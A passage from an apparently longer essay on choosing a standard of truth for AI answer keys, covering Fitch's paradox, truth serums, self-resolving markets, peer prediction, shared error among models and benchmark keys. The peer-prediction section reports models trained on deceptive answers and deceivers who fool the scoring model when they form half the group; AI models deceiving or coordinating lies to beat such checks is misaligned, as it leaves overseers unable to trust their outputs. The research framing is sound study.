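Vague words raise a similar dispute. If a man has lost about half his hair, we could count every remaining hair and still not know whether to call him bald. Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists think baldness begins at an exact number of hairs that nobody can discover. Their opponents reply that people's use of the word never fixed such a number, so there is nothing to discover in borderline cases.

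### The Church–Fitch argument

The Church–Fitch argument, or knowability paradox, is more general than these cases because it relies only on logic and two simple principles about knowledge. Someone who ties truth to inquiry would not answer it by explaining away the cases one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the logician Alonzo Church, acting as an anonymous referee, sent the argument to Frederic Fitch in 1945, and Fitch published it in 1963.

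The argument concerns truths that nobody ever knows, unlike the rain, which the Athenians knew about. Suppose nobody ever counted the leaves that were on a certain olive tree at noon that day. Either "the number of leaves was even" or "the number of leaves was odd" is true. Let $p$ be the true statement, let $Kp$ mean that somebody knows $p$ at some time, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is possible that".

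1. Assume that every truth is knowable: for any statement $q$, if $q$ is true, then $\Diamond Kq$.
2. Nobody ever knows $p$, so this is a truth: $p \wedge \neg Kp$.
3. By line 1, it is possible to know that truth: $\Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
4. Suppose somebody does know it: $K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
5. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them: $Kp \wedge K\neg Kp$.
6. People can only know what is true, so the second half of line 5 gives $\neg Kp$. Together with the first half, this is a contradiction: $Kp \wedge \neg Kp$.
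7. Lines 4 to 6 would lead to a contradiction in any possible situation, so nobody could know it: $\neg\Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$.
8. Line 7 contradicts line 3. So if line 1 is right, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. Therefore, somebody at some time knows every truth: for any $q$, if $q$ is true, then $Kq$.

Almost nobody believes line 9, so line 1 seems to be false. Somebody could easily have counted the leaves, so $p$ itself could have been known. But nobody could have known that $p$ was true *and* that nobody would ever know it, since counting the leaves would have made the second part false. The chameleon that blushes when anyone looks at it presents the same difficulty.

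Williamson thinks the argument is an embarrassment for philosophers who overlooked a simple counterexample, not a paradox. Others find it suspicious that a few lines of logic could lead from the modest claim that every truth can be known to the absurd claim that every truth is known by somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether the argument goes wrong, or where.

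### Replies to the argument

Neil Tennant restricts line 1 to statements that somebody could know without contradiction. This blocks line 3 and leaves the rest of the theory unchanged. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant's reply seems fair. He says that realists and their opponents disagree about whether the way the world is can make a fact unknowable, and that truths which logic alone makes unknowable distract from that question.

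Brogaard and Salerno raise a more technical objection by rebuilding the paradox without breaking Tennant's rule. They assume that whoever knows something can be said to know that they know it, and that whatever it is possible to know is true. If $p$ is an unknown truth, it is possible to know $p$, so it is possible to know that somebody knows $p$, so somebody does know $p$, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ is unknown. But the second assumption is very strong. Even if it isn't snowing in Athens today, it is possible, in the ordinary sense, for somebody to know that it is, since it could have snowed. Tennant accepts some principle of this form, but someone who claims only that truths are knowable doesn't need it.

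Michael Dummett restricts line 1 further, to "basic" statements, and defines the truth of other statements in terms of these. For example, "$p$ and $q$" is true if both parts are. The troublesome statement in line 2 is compound, so line 1 no longer applies to it. Tennant objects that Dummett's rule also excludes many compound statements that people obviously can know. Dummett also doesn't say whether "somebody knows $p$" is basic. If it is, Brogaard and Salerno's argument is a more direct problem for him, because he holds that a basic statement is true whenever it can be known.

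Both restricted principles are compatible with lost facts, provided that "can know" covers people who were there or could have been. An Athenian could have looked out of the window or counted the leaves. The claim that someone could have known is much weaker than Peirce's claim that later investigators would eventually find out, and it doesn't help a developer who needs a label now.

Dorothy Edgington keeps line 1 for all truths but changes what people have to be able to know. If $A$ means "in the actual situation", her principle is

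$$Ap \rightarrow \Diamond K Ap.$$

If $p$ is actually true, then somebody in some possible situation could know that it is true in *ours*. For example, an Athenian who counted the leaves and found an even number could know that if nobody had counted them, the number would still have been even and nobody would have known. There is no contradiction, because the knowledge and the ignorance belong to different situations.

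Williamson asks how the person in the other situation could think about ours in particular without any contact with it. Edgington answers that the two situations can share a history until the counting starts. This works well for leaves, because counting doesn't change their number. A harder objection is that her principle covers only necessary truths, because if something is true in the actual situation, then it is true in every possible situation that it is true in the actual one. People who connect truth with knowledge usually want their claim to cover contingent truths, such as how many leaves there are.

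The intuitionist reply is to question the logic. Williamson described this reply in 1982 without endorsing the theory behind it. Intuitionists accept line 8, that there is no truth nobody ever knows, but reject the step to line 9 because they think that proving a statement can't be false falls short of proving it. They can consistently add that not every truth is known.

The intuitionist's position is hard to accept outside mathematics. Even for an intuitionist, line 8 implies that if nobody ever knows $p$, then $p$ is not the case. Nobody ever knows that the number of leaves was even, so it wasn't even. But nobody ever knows that it wasn't even, so it is not the case that it wasn't even, which contradicts the first conclusion. The intuitionist therefore has to deny that there are any statements nobody ever decides, and can say only that not all statements get decided. Dummett welcomed these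 consequences. They make some sense if people construct mathematical truths by proving them, but the leaves were on the tree whether or not anyone proved anything about them.

Misak's pragmatism avoids much of this trouble because she doesn't define truth as what inquiry would reach. She treats the principle that every statement is either true or false as an assumption inquirers have to make about the questions they take up, not a law covering every statement. A pragmatist can therefore accept that there are lost facts without promising that anyone will recover them. A realist will find this too weak, since our reason for thinking the leaves had a definite number comes from what we know about trees, and would be just as good if nobody ever inquired into anything.

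### What to answer about a lost fact

The four truth standards give different instructions about the rain in Athens:

| Truth standard | Answer |
|---|---|
| The facts themselves | "True" or "false", but nobody can write the label. A model trained on other outcomes would give a probability |
| Evidence available at the time | A probability based on the climate of Athens |
| Expert consensus | "Unknown", since historians would agree that nobody knows |
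| Idealized inquiry | "Not settled", permanently, or "no fact of the matter" if truth is only what inquiry would find |

Peirce came close to the last answer in 1878. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and wrote that calling it soft would not be false, only an awkward way to arrange the facts. In 1905 he took this back and insisted that the diamond had really been hard. Wright's version of the standard also allows for a fact about the rain, because an Athenian was well placed to judge.

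The three answers make different claims. Suppose it rains in Athens on about one day in six. "The probability is one in six" describes how strongly the evidence supports rain, "unknown" describes what people know, and "there is no fact of the matter" describes the world. A model can truthfully give the first two together, and doing so is most useful. If somebody later found a diary that mentioned rain that day, the first two answers would have been right until the discovery, but the third would have been wrong all along.

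A single probability can't express doubt about whether there is a fact. Someone might give a 50% chance that the continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false, and split the rest evenly between true and false. They should then say it has a 25% chance of being true, which a listener would take to mean that it is probably false. It would be clearer to give three probabilities: 25% true, 25% false and 50% neither. For the leaves, the three would be 50%, 50% and 0%.

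Language models may have some basis for answering "true", "false" or "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the internal activity of 16 open models to classify statements into these three categories, and found a distinct signal for "neither". But that signal would not by itself separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that have no answer. A developer who labels both "not settled" would teach the model to treat them alike.

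### Prelec's truth serum

A developer can check a probability of rain against weather records from other days. Many lost facts have no comparable statistics, for instance whether a treaty destroyed long ago had a secret clause. A developer can still compare people's answers with one another, but rewarding simple agreement would encourage everyone to give the popular answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to remove this incentive by rewarding answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

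Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer $k$ and predicts the shares $y_j$ scores

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the actual share who give answer $j$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$. The first term is positive when $k$ is more common than predicted. The second is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and is zero when they are exactly right.

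Suppose 100 historians all start out thinking that the treaty is as likely as not to have a secret clause. They know that if it has one, 40% of them will have found a hint of it, and if it doesn't, 10% will have found a misleading hint. By Bayes' rule, a historian with a hint becomes 80% confident of the clause and answers "yes", while a historian without one drops to 40% and answers "no". The first expects $0.8\times40\%+0.2\times10\%=34\%$ of the group to answer "yes", and the second expects 22%.

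Now suppose the clause existed, so 40 historians say "yes" and 60 say "no". The geometric means of the predictions are 26.2% for "yes" and 73.0% for "no", which makes the first term of the score

$$\log\frac{0.40}{0.262}\approx 0.42 \text{ for "yes"}, \qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.730}\approx -0.20 \text{ for "no"}.$$

The minority scores higher, even though most historians disagree with it. The second term widens the gap slightly, and the final scores are 0.42 for the minority and −0.28 for the majority.

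The historians don't know in advance which answer will win, but each still expects to do best by answering honestly. A historian with a hint expects the first term to be 0.17 for "yes" and −0.12 for "no". One without a hint expects 0.02 for "no" and −0.33 for "yes". Their expectations differ because each historian can infer something about what others have seen from their own evidence. A historian with a hint concludes that hints are probably fairly common, and that colleagues without one will underestimate how common.

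In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same idea to choose an answer instead of paying people for theirs. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted on average. The historians predict, on average, that 26.8% will say "yes", but 40% do, so the method picks "yes" even though the majority disagrees. Without the clause, only 10% would have said "yes" against an average prediction of 23.2%, so the method would have picked "no".

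A well-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly think it is, and those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong. According to PsyPost, almost everyone therefore expected others to answer "yes", and "no" was more common than expected. The method needs only one question, so it could in principle apply to a one-off historical dispute.

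But both methods depend on evidence that reaches some of the respondents. If no trace of the treaty survives, the same number of historians will believe in the clause whether or not it existed, so no formula can recover the answer from their replies. False evidence is worse, because it can lead the method to the wrong answer. Suppose there was no clause, but 40 of the historians have read a forged memoir that mentions one, and nobody suspects the forgery. If all the historians make the same predictions as before, the numbers don't change, and the method picks "yes". The score rewards historians for honestly reporting what they believe, but it cannot detect that the 40 are all wrong for the same reason.

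### Markets that resolve themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays people once the event has happened or failed to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that needs no outcome. They had in mind questions such as the causal effects of a policy, which would include the effect of a minimum wage on employment. The market works like this:

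1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give a probability of their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The final forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the probability towards it, and lose money if they moved it away.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

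If the final forecast gives probability $r_i$ to outcome $i$, and a forecaster changed the market's probability from $q_i^{\text{old}}$ to $q_i^{\text{new}}$, the payment is

$$\sum_i r_i \log\frac{q_i^{\text{new}}}{q_i^{\text{old}}}.$$

For example, someone who raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 earns about 0.17 if the market closes at 0.8, and loses about 0.17 if it closes at 0.4. A group that repeats the same number earns nothing.

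Without the flat fee, someone who forecasts just before the end could exaggerate, pull the last forecaster toward their view, and profit from the agreement. If enough people with their own evidence forecast in between, the exaggeration has little effect on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough of these people, each forecaster does best to report honestly as long as the others do too.

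The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from the same starting probabilities, and that once you know the truth, learning one person's evidence tells you nothing more about another's. Forecasters who have all read the same flawed study violate the second assumption. Their final forecast will contain the study's mistake, and the market will pay those who moved the forecast towards that mistake.

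Srinivasan and colleagues left empirical tests to later work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary trading would work this way: a market that resolves to its own final price is a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected it to settle on the replication results, so its success is no evidence that people would forecast well if they knew that only the final price mattered.

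### Peer prediction with language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which makes them convenient subjects for methods of this kind. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict somebody else's. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant $t$'s answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading participant $s$'s answer $A_s$. Participant $s$ scores

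$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.92. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate other people's answers, including their mistakes, while a misleading answer makes other answers harder to predict.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters and worked without being given the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. Small experts generally did surprisingly well, perhaps because an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely on the participants' answers, so the difference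 between a helpful answer and a misleading one matters more.

But the correlation between the scores and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, only 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Questions about lost facts mostly belong to history, where this evidence is least encouraging.

The method can also fail when many participants deceive. In one test with four participants, the expert favoured the deceivers when they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert did better, but Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against participants who coordinate their lies.

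Two other papers use related methods that need no answer key. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has several models judge another model's answers and scores the judges against one another. This improved accuracy without further training, though only on factual questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines models' answers by estimating how well each model's answers predict the others'.

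### Shared error

All these methods treat other respondents' answers as evidence about the truth, so they fail when respondents make the same mistakes. Language models are especially prone to this because they learn from much the same text. When models wrongly answered multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

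Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular method in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times and compared five ways of combining the 125 answers. None was consistently better than taking a single answer. On a small set of very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and these groups of models rarely contained one. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the truth.

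Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain why the models agree. When researchers showed models a random string of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed well above chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. A developer who saw only the answers could mistake this agreement for evidence that the models had independently discovered something.

Agreement between models is more informative when their wrong answers tend to differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had different models assess 12 candidate solutions per reasoning problem. Their consensus identified correct solutions better than the other methods that didn't use the answer key, because the models made different errors. There are many ways to get a long calculation wrong, so two models that reach the same result are probably right. A question about a lost fact often has only two possible answers, one of which may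 be an attractive myth, so models can more easily agree on the wrong one. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that diversity helps when errors are weakly correlated, and that a spread of estimates alone is not enough.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

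$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 3.7% if the correlation were 0.3. In one comparison based on the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, which works even for lost facts. The developer asks separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "it rained in Athens that day" and "it stayed dry in Athens that day". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whatever the weather was. The rate of shared error is at least as high as the rate at which this happens. The check misses every case in which both models consistently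 accept the same falsehood, and training for consistency would not remove those errors.

To estimate how many errors of that kind remain, a developer needs questions that resemble those about lost facts but have recorded answers. For example, the developer could ask models about the weather on days covered by an unpublished eighteenth-century diary, which they couldn't have read. The developer could then apply the truth serum or peer prediction to their answers and check the results against the diary.

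## How the standard changes a truthfulness test

People who design truthfulness tests usually lack a direct record of the facts, such as a daily weather diary, so they take their answers from encyclopedias, published studies or hired experts. Choosing a source also means choosing a standard of truth, and a model's score depends partly on that choice.

*Innovation* (2026) describes an extreme example from the theory of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods. One mathematical framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text came from. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

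### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They tested their early questions on GPT-3 and kept the 437 that it didn't consistently answer correctly, then wrote another 380 of the same kind without testing them first.

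TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that is true only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. The stated standard is therefore the facts themselves, which the paper compares to the standard used for scientific articles. But most of the true answers in the answer key come from Wikipedia or a similar page, so in practice the key follows the public evidence. The facts and the public evidence give the same answer about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, but they would not necessarily do so for an open conjecture.

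People graded the answers with thirteen labels, each worth a fixed number of points between 0 and 1. "True" is worth 1, "mostly true" 0.9 and "false" 0, and an answer counts as truthful if it gets at least 0.5. An answer that repeats a misconception still fails if it includes a caveat. For example, an answer that people use "around 10%" of their brains gets 0.2 even if the model adds that it isn't sure of the exact figure. But "I have no comment" gets 1 because it asserts nothing false, so Lin and colleagues also scored how informative each answer was.

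The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned people's misconceptions better. The 58% depends heavily on the rule that silence counts as truthful, because the model was told to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With ordinary instructions, the same model was truthful on only 20% of the questions. The cautious instructions raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative only from 18% to 21%.

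The answer key was also open to dispute. One outside researcher reviewed 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the key on 7%. Another answered 250 questions, and 6% of those answers were false according to the key. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to haste, since both people spent less than two minutes per question. They reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous, and estimated that even without this change people would disagree with 2–6% of their verdicts. If one model scores 93% and another 96%, the second may only be interpreting ambiguous questions more like the designers do.

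Models have since come close to that limit on at least one version of the task, judging ready-made answers. Wen and colleagues' unsupervised method judged about 91% of them correctly. But judging an answer is easier than writing one, and the questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. A high score today shows that a model avoids some famous misconceptions, but it is little evidence of how the model handles contested or unsettled questions.

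### How marking treats doubt

TruthfulQA is unusual in giving a model full marks for truthfulness even if it declines to answer every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

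Marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under this marking, a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer always earns nothing.

They propose that a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the question. A model with credence $p$ in its answer then expects

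$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for giving it, which is more than zero exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. The random birthday now has an expected score of about −2.99. Stating the threshold matters because the best amount of caution depends on it, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about.

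But as with any reward based on labels, $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the grader marking its answer right. The answer key must therefore be correct for the penalty to discourage false answers.

### Five claims under four keys

A small test shows how much the key matters. It has five claims, all dated April 2026:

1. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level.
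2. Erdős's unit distance conjecture is true.
3. A higher minimum wage reduces employment.
4. A certain food additive is harmless.
5. At noon on the day Socrates turned thirty, a certain olive tree in Athens had an even number of leaves.

Suppose that in April a food safety agency called a food additive harmless, and nearly all toxicologists agreed. A few new studies pointed to harm, but most of the toxicologists hadn't read them. In October a large trial confirmed the harm and the agency reversed its position, as the WHO did on whether Covid-19 is airborne.

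Each standard gives a different key:

| Claim | Facts | Evidence in April | Expert consensus in April | Idealized inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | True | 1 | True | True |
| Unit distance conjecture | False | 0.7 | True | False |
| Minimum wage | No label | 0.55 | Not settled | No label |
| Food additive | False | 0.4 | True | False |
| Olive leaves | No label | 0.5 | Not settled | Not settled |

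The probabilities are illustrative. The 0.55 is the average of the two economists' credences in the earlier example, and the consensus key is based on what most experts believe, even if they don't consider the question settled. Nobody could have written the facts key or the idealized inquiry key in April, so both rely on hindsight. Neither has a label for the minimum wage because nobody yet knows the answer or what a long enough inquiry would conclude. The idealized inquiry key does have a label for the leaves, since we can be confident that no inquiry will ever count them.

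Three hypothetical models follow different policies. The first repeats the expert consensus as fact and gives no answer when there is no consensus. The second always states the probability that the evidence supports. The third answers only if it is more than 75% sure.

| Claim | Repeat the consensus | State probabilities | Abstain when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | True | 1 | True |
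| Unit distance conjecture | True | 0.7 | No answer |
| Minimum wage | No answer | 0.55 | No answer |
| Food additive | True | 0.4 | No answer |
| Olive leaves | No answer | 0.5 | No answer |

To grade probabilities and flat answers together, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the claim, and let $y$ be 1 if the key has "true" and 0 if it has "false". The score is

$$1-4(q-y)^2.$$

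A flat answer counts as a probability of 1 or 0, so it earns 1 point if it is right and −3 if it is wrong, as in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with $t=0.75$. Leaving a question unanswered earns 0, the same as giving a probability of 0.5. This scoring rule is a version of the Brier score, so a model gets its highest expected score by reporting its real credence in the label.

The other labels need rules of their own. If the label is a probability, the score is the average that the answer would earn if the claim were true with that probability. For example, a flat "true" on the conjecture earns $0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$ under the evidence key. If the label is "not settled", giving no answer earns 1, a flat answer −3 and a probability 0. Claims without a label don't count. The totals below list the claims in order:

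| Key | Repeat the consensus | State probabilities | Abstain when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 − 3 − 3 = −5 | 1 − 0.96 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 1 + 0 + 0 = **1** |
| Evidence | 1 − 0.2 + 0 − 1.4 + 0 = −0.6 | 1 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = **1.21** | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Consensus | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = **5** | 1 + 0.64 + 0 − 0.44 + 0 = 1.20 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Idealized inquiry | 1 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −4 | 1 − 0.96 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.40 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = **2** |

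Each policy comes first under at least one key. Repeating the consensus gets full marks under the consensus key and comes last under the other three. A policy predictably wins under the key it copies, so the comparison under the facts key is more useful. Abstaining scores higher there than stating probabilities, even though the probabilities were the best anyone could have given in April.

That result depends on which claims are in the test. If the conjecture had been true, the model that states probabilities would have scored 2.00 under the facts key and beaten the one that abstains. Over many claims that the evidence supports to degree 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.16 points more per claim than abstaining does. But this test includes a famous upset, and a designer who collects such cases will make good use of evidence score worse than abstaining. Choosing upsets also lowers the score of the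 model that repeats the consensus. If experts are right about a share $r$ of the claims, repeating them earns $r-3(1-r)=4r-3$ points per claim, which beats abstaining whenever they are right more than 75% of the time. In this test they were right about only one of the three claims that have a label in the facts key.

The scoring rule can also change the ranking, even when the answer key stays the same. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and counts a probability above 0.5 as "true" and one below 0.5 as "false". Under the facts key, the model that states probabilities now gets 2 out of 3, because its 0.4 for the additive counts as "false". The other two models get 1 each, so the model that abstains no longer leads.

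### Mistakes in expert keys

For difficult subjects, test designers often ask experts to write the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers hadn't required a full accuracy check.

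The organizers then ran their own check on a set of health-related questions. Experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count an answer as disputed. FutureHouse had compared the key with published evidence, whereas the organizers counted experts' objections. So a key's error rate depends on the standard the auditors use and on how much agreement they require.

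The organizers' selection method probably made the errors more common. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a model that gives the right answer to a question with a faulty key is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had a faulty key, and models could answer 80% of the others. Of every 100 questions, the models would be marked wrong on 19 sound ones and almost all of the 5 faulty ones, so about 21% of the surviving questions would be faulty. Lin and colleagues used a similar filter for part of TruthfulQA, though their questions were much easier to check.

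Faulty keys also limit what a high score can mean. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 82%. A model that scores 90% must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it has seen the key.

### When a model scores below chance

Specialists can look up the answer to a chemistry question, but for many judgments about research nobody has an answer yet, so an answer key can only record what experts think. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They write that for tasks this hard to verify, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

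Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, preferences that a researcher was strongly confident in matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. The final answer key has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

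This is a consensus standard that leaves out most of the contested cases. Baig and colleagues reviewed the discussions and found several reasons why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could in principle settle. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, so there may be no single right answer. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A label based on the researchers' agreement doesn't record which kind of disagreement, if any, they had about a pair.

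The best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because the researchers had discussed their labels with a colleague, while the models answered without such a discussion. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

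If a score like that isn't just bad luck, there are two ways to read it. Either the model is a poor judge of research, or the experts are wrong in a way that it isn't. Let $a$ be the probability that the expert label picks the proposal that would really turn out better, and $m$ the same probability for the model. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$am+(1-a)(1-m).$$

Suppose a model agrees with the key 44% of the time. We would see this if the experts were right 70% of the time and the model 35%, or if the experts were right 40% of the time and the model 80%. Agreement among the experts doesn't rule out either case. If their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement fits experts who are right 87% of the time and experts who are right 13% of the time equally well.

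Experienced researchers are unlikely to be worse than chance at judging work in their own field, so the model is more likely to be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, provides some outside evidence for this, reporting that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants. That would make it bad at predicting which proposal a researcher prefers, though not necessarily at predicting which one would succeed. But experts can share a fashion or a false assumption, as most specialists probably did about the unit distance conjecture, so it is still worth testing whether the researchers are wrong.

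Testers can start with simple checks. Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed this question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of those 18 right. A score that far below chance suggests that the model systematically misunderstood the task. If Astra's low score disappears after the same change, it gives no reason to doubt the experts.

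If it doesn't disappear, testers could show the model's reasons to new experts without revealing which answer came from the model. Experts who had misread a proposal or missed an earlier study might change their minds. Such changes would be some evidence against the label, although a persuasive model can also convince people of something false.

The most direct test is to carry out both proposals in a random sample of pairs and compare the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) ran a similar test of a narrower skill. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions and was scored on the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE.

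These results are compatible, because Sherburn's models worked on a problem somebody had already chosen, while TASTE is partly about which problems are worth choosing. The contrast still shows that a model's failure to match experts' preferences is weak evidence about its results. But running the proposals would cost far more than asking ten people to read them, and some safety research concerns future AI systems, which nobody can experiment on yet. After the experiments, people would still have to judge which finding was more important.

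### Dated and provisional labels

Test designers have to choose a standard, but they can record their choice and make the labels easier to correct. The simplest step is to date every label and note its source, since even a careful answer key goes out of date. TruthfulQA labels one of its example answers, that hitting your children is illegal in the UK, as mostly untrue. Wales joined Scotland in banning the practice in 2022, so the answer is closer to the truth now than when the researchers wrote the key.

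A dated label can be awkward to use later. If a tester asks in December whether the evidence in April supported the unit distance conjecture, a model that has read the disproof has to ignore it and reconstruct what people knew in April. Most testers don't want to measure that skill. If the tester instead asks whether the conjecture is true, somebody has to keep the answer key up to date. At half an hour per question, checking all of Humanity's Last Exam once would take 1,250 hours of expert time.

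Designers can also allow the label "not settled", which spares graders from guessing. But two of the five labels in the consensus key above are "not settled", so a model that never answers gets those two right without knowing anything. Designers can subtract points for not answering settled questions, but then they have to decide how bad it is to withhold a well-known fact compared with getting it wrong. Somebody also has to decide when a question is settled, and a company whose additive looks harmful would have good reason to argue that it isn't.

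On questions like the minimum wage, a range of probabilities, such as the two economists' 0.31 to 0.80, may be fairer than any single label. But the scoring rule is no longer proper within the range, so a model whose real credence is 0.75 can report 0.4 without penalty. Ranges also tend to include 0.5, so a model could do well on contested questions by always answering 0.5, without weighing any evidence. Narrower ranges would help, but experts who can't agree on the answer may not agree on a narrow range.

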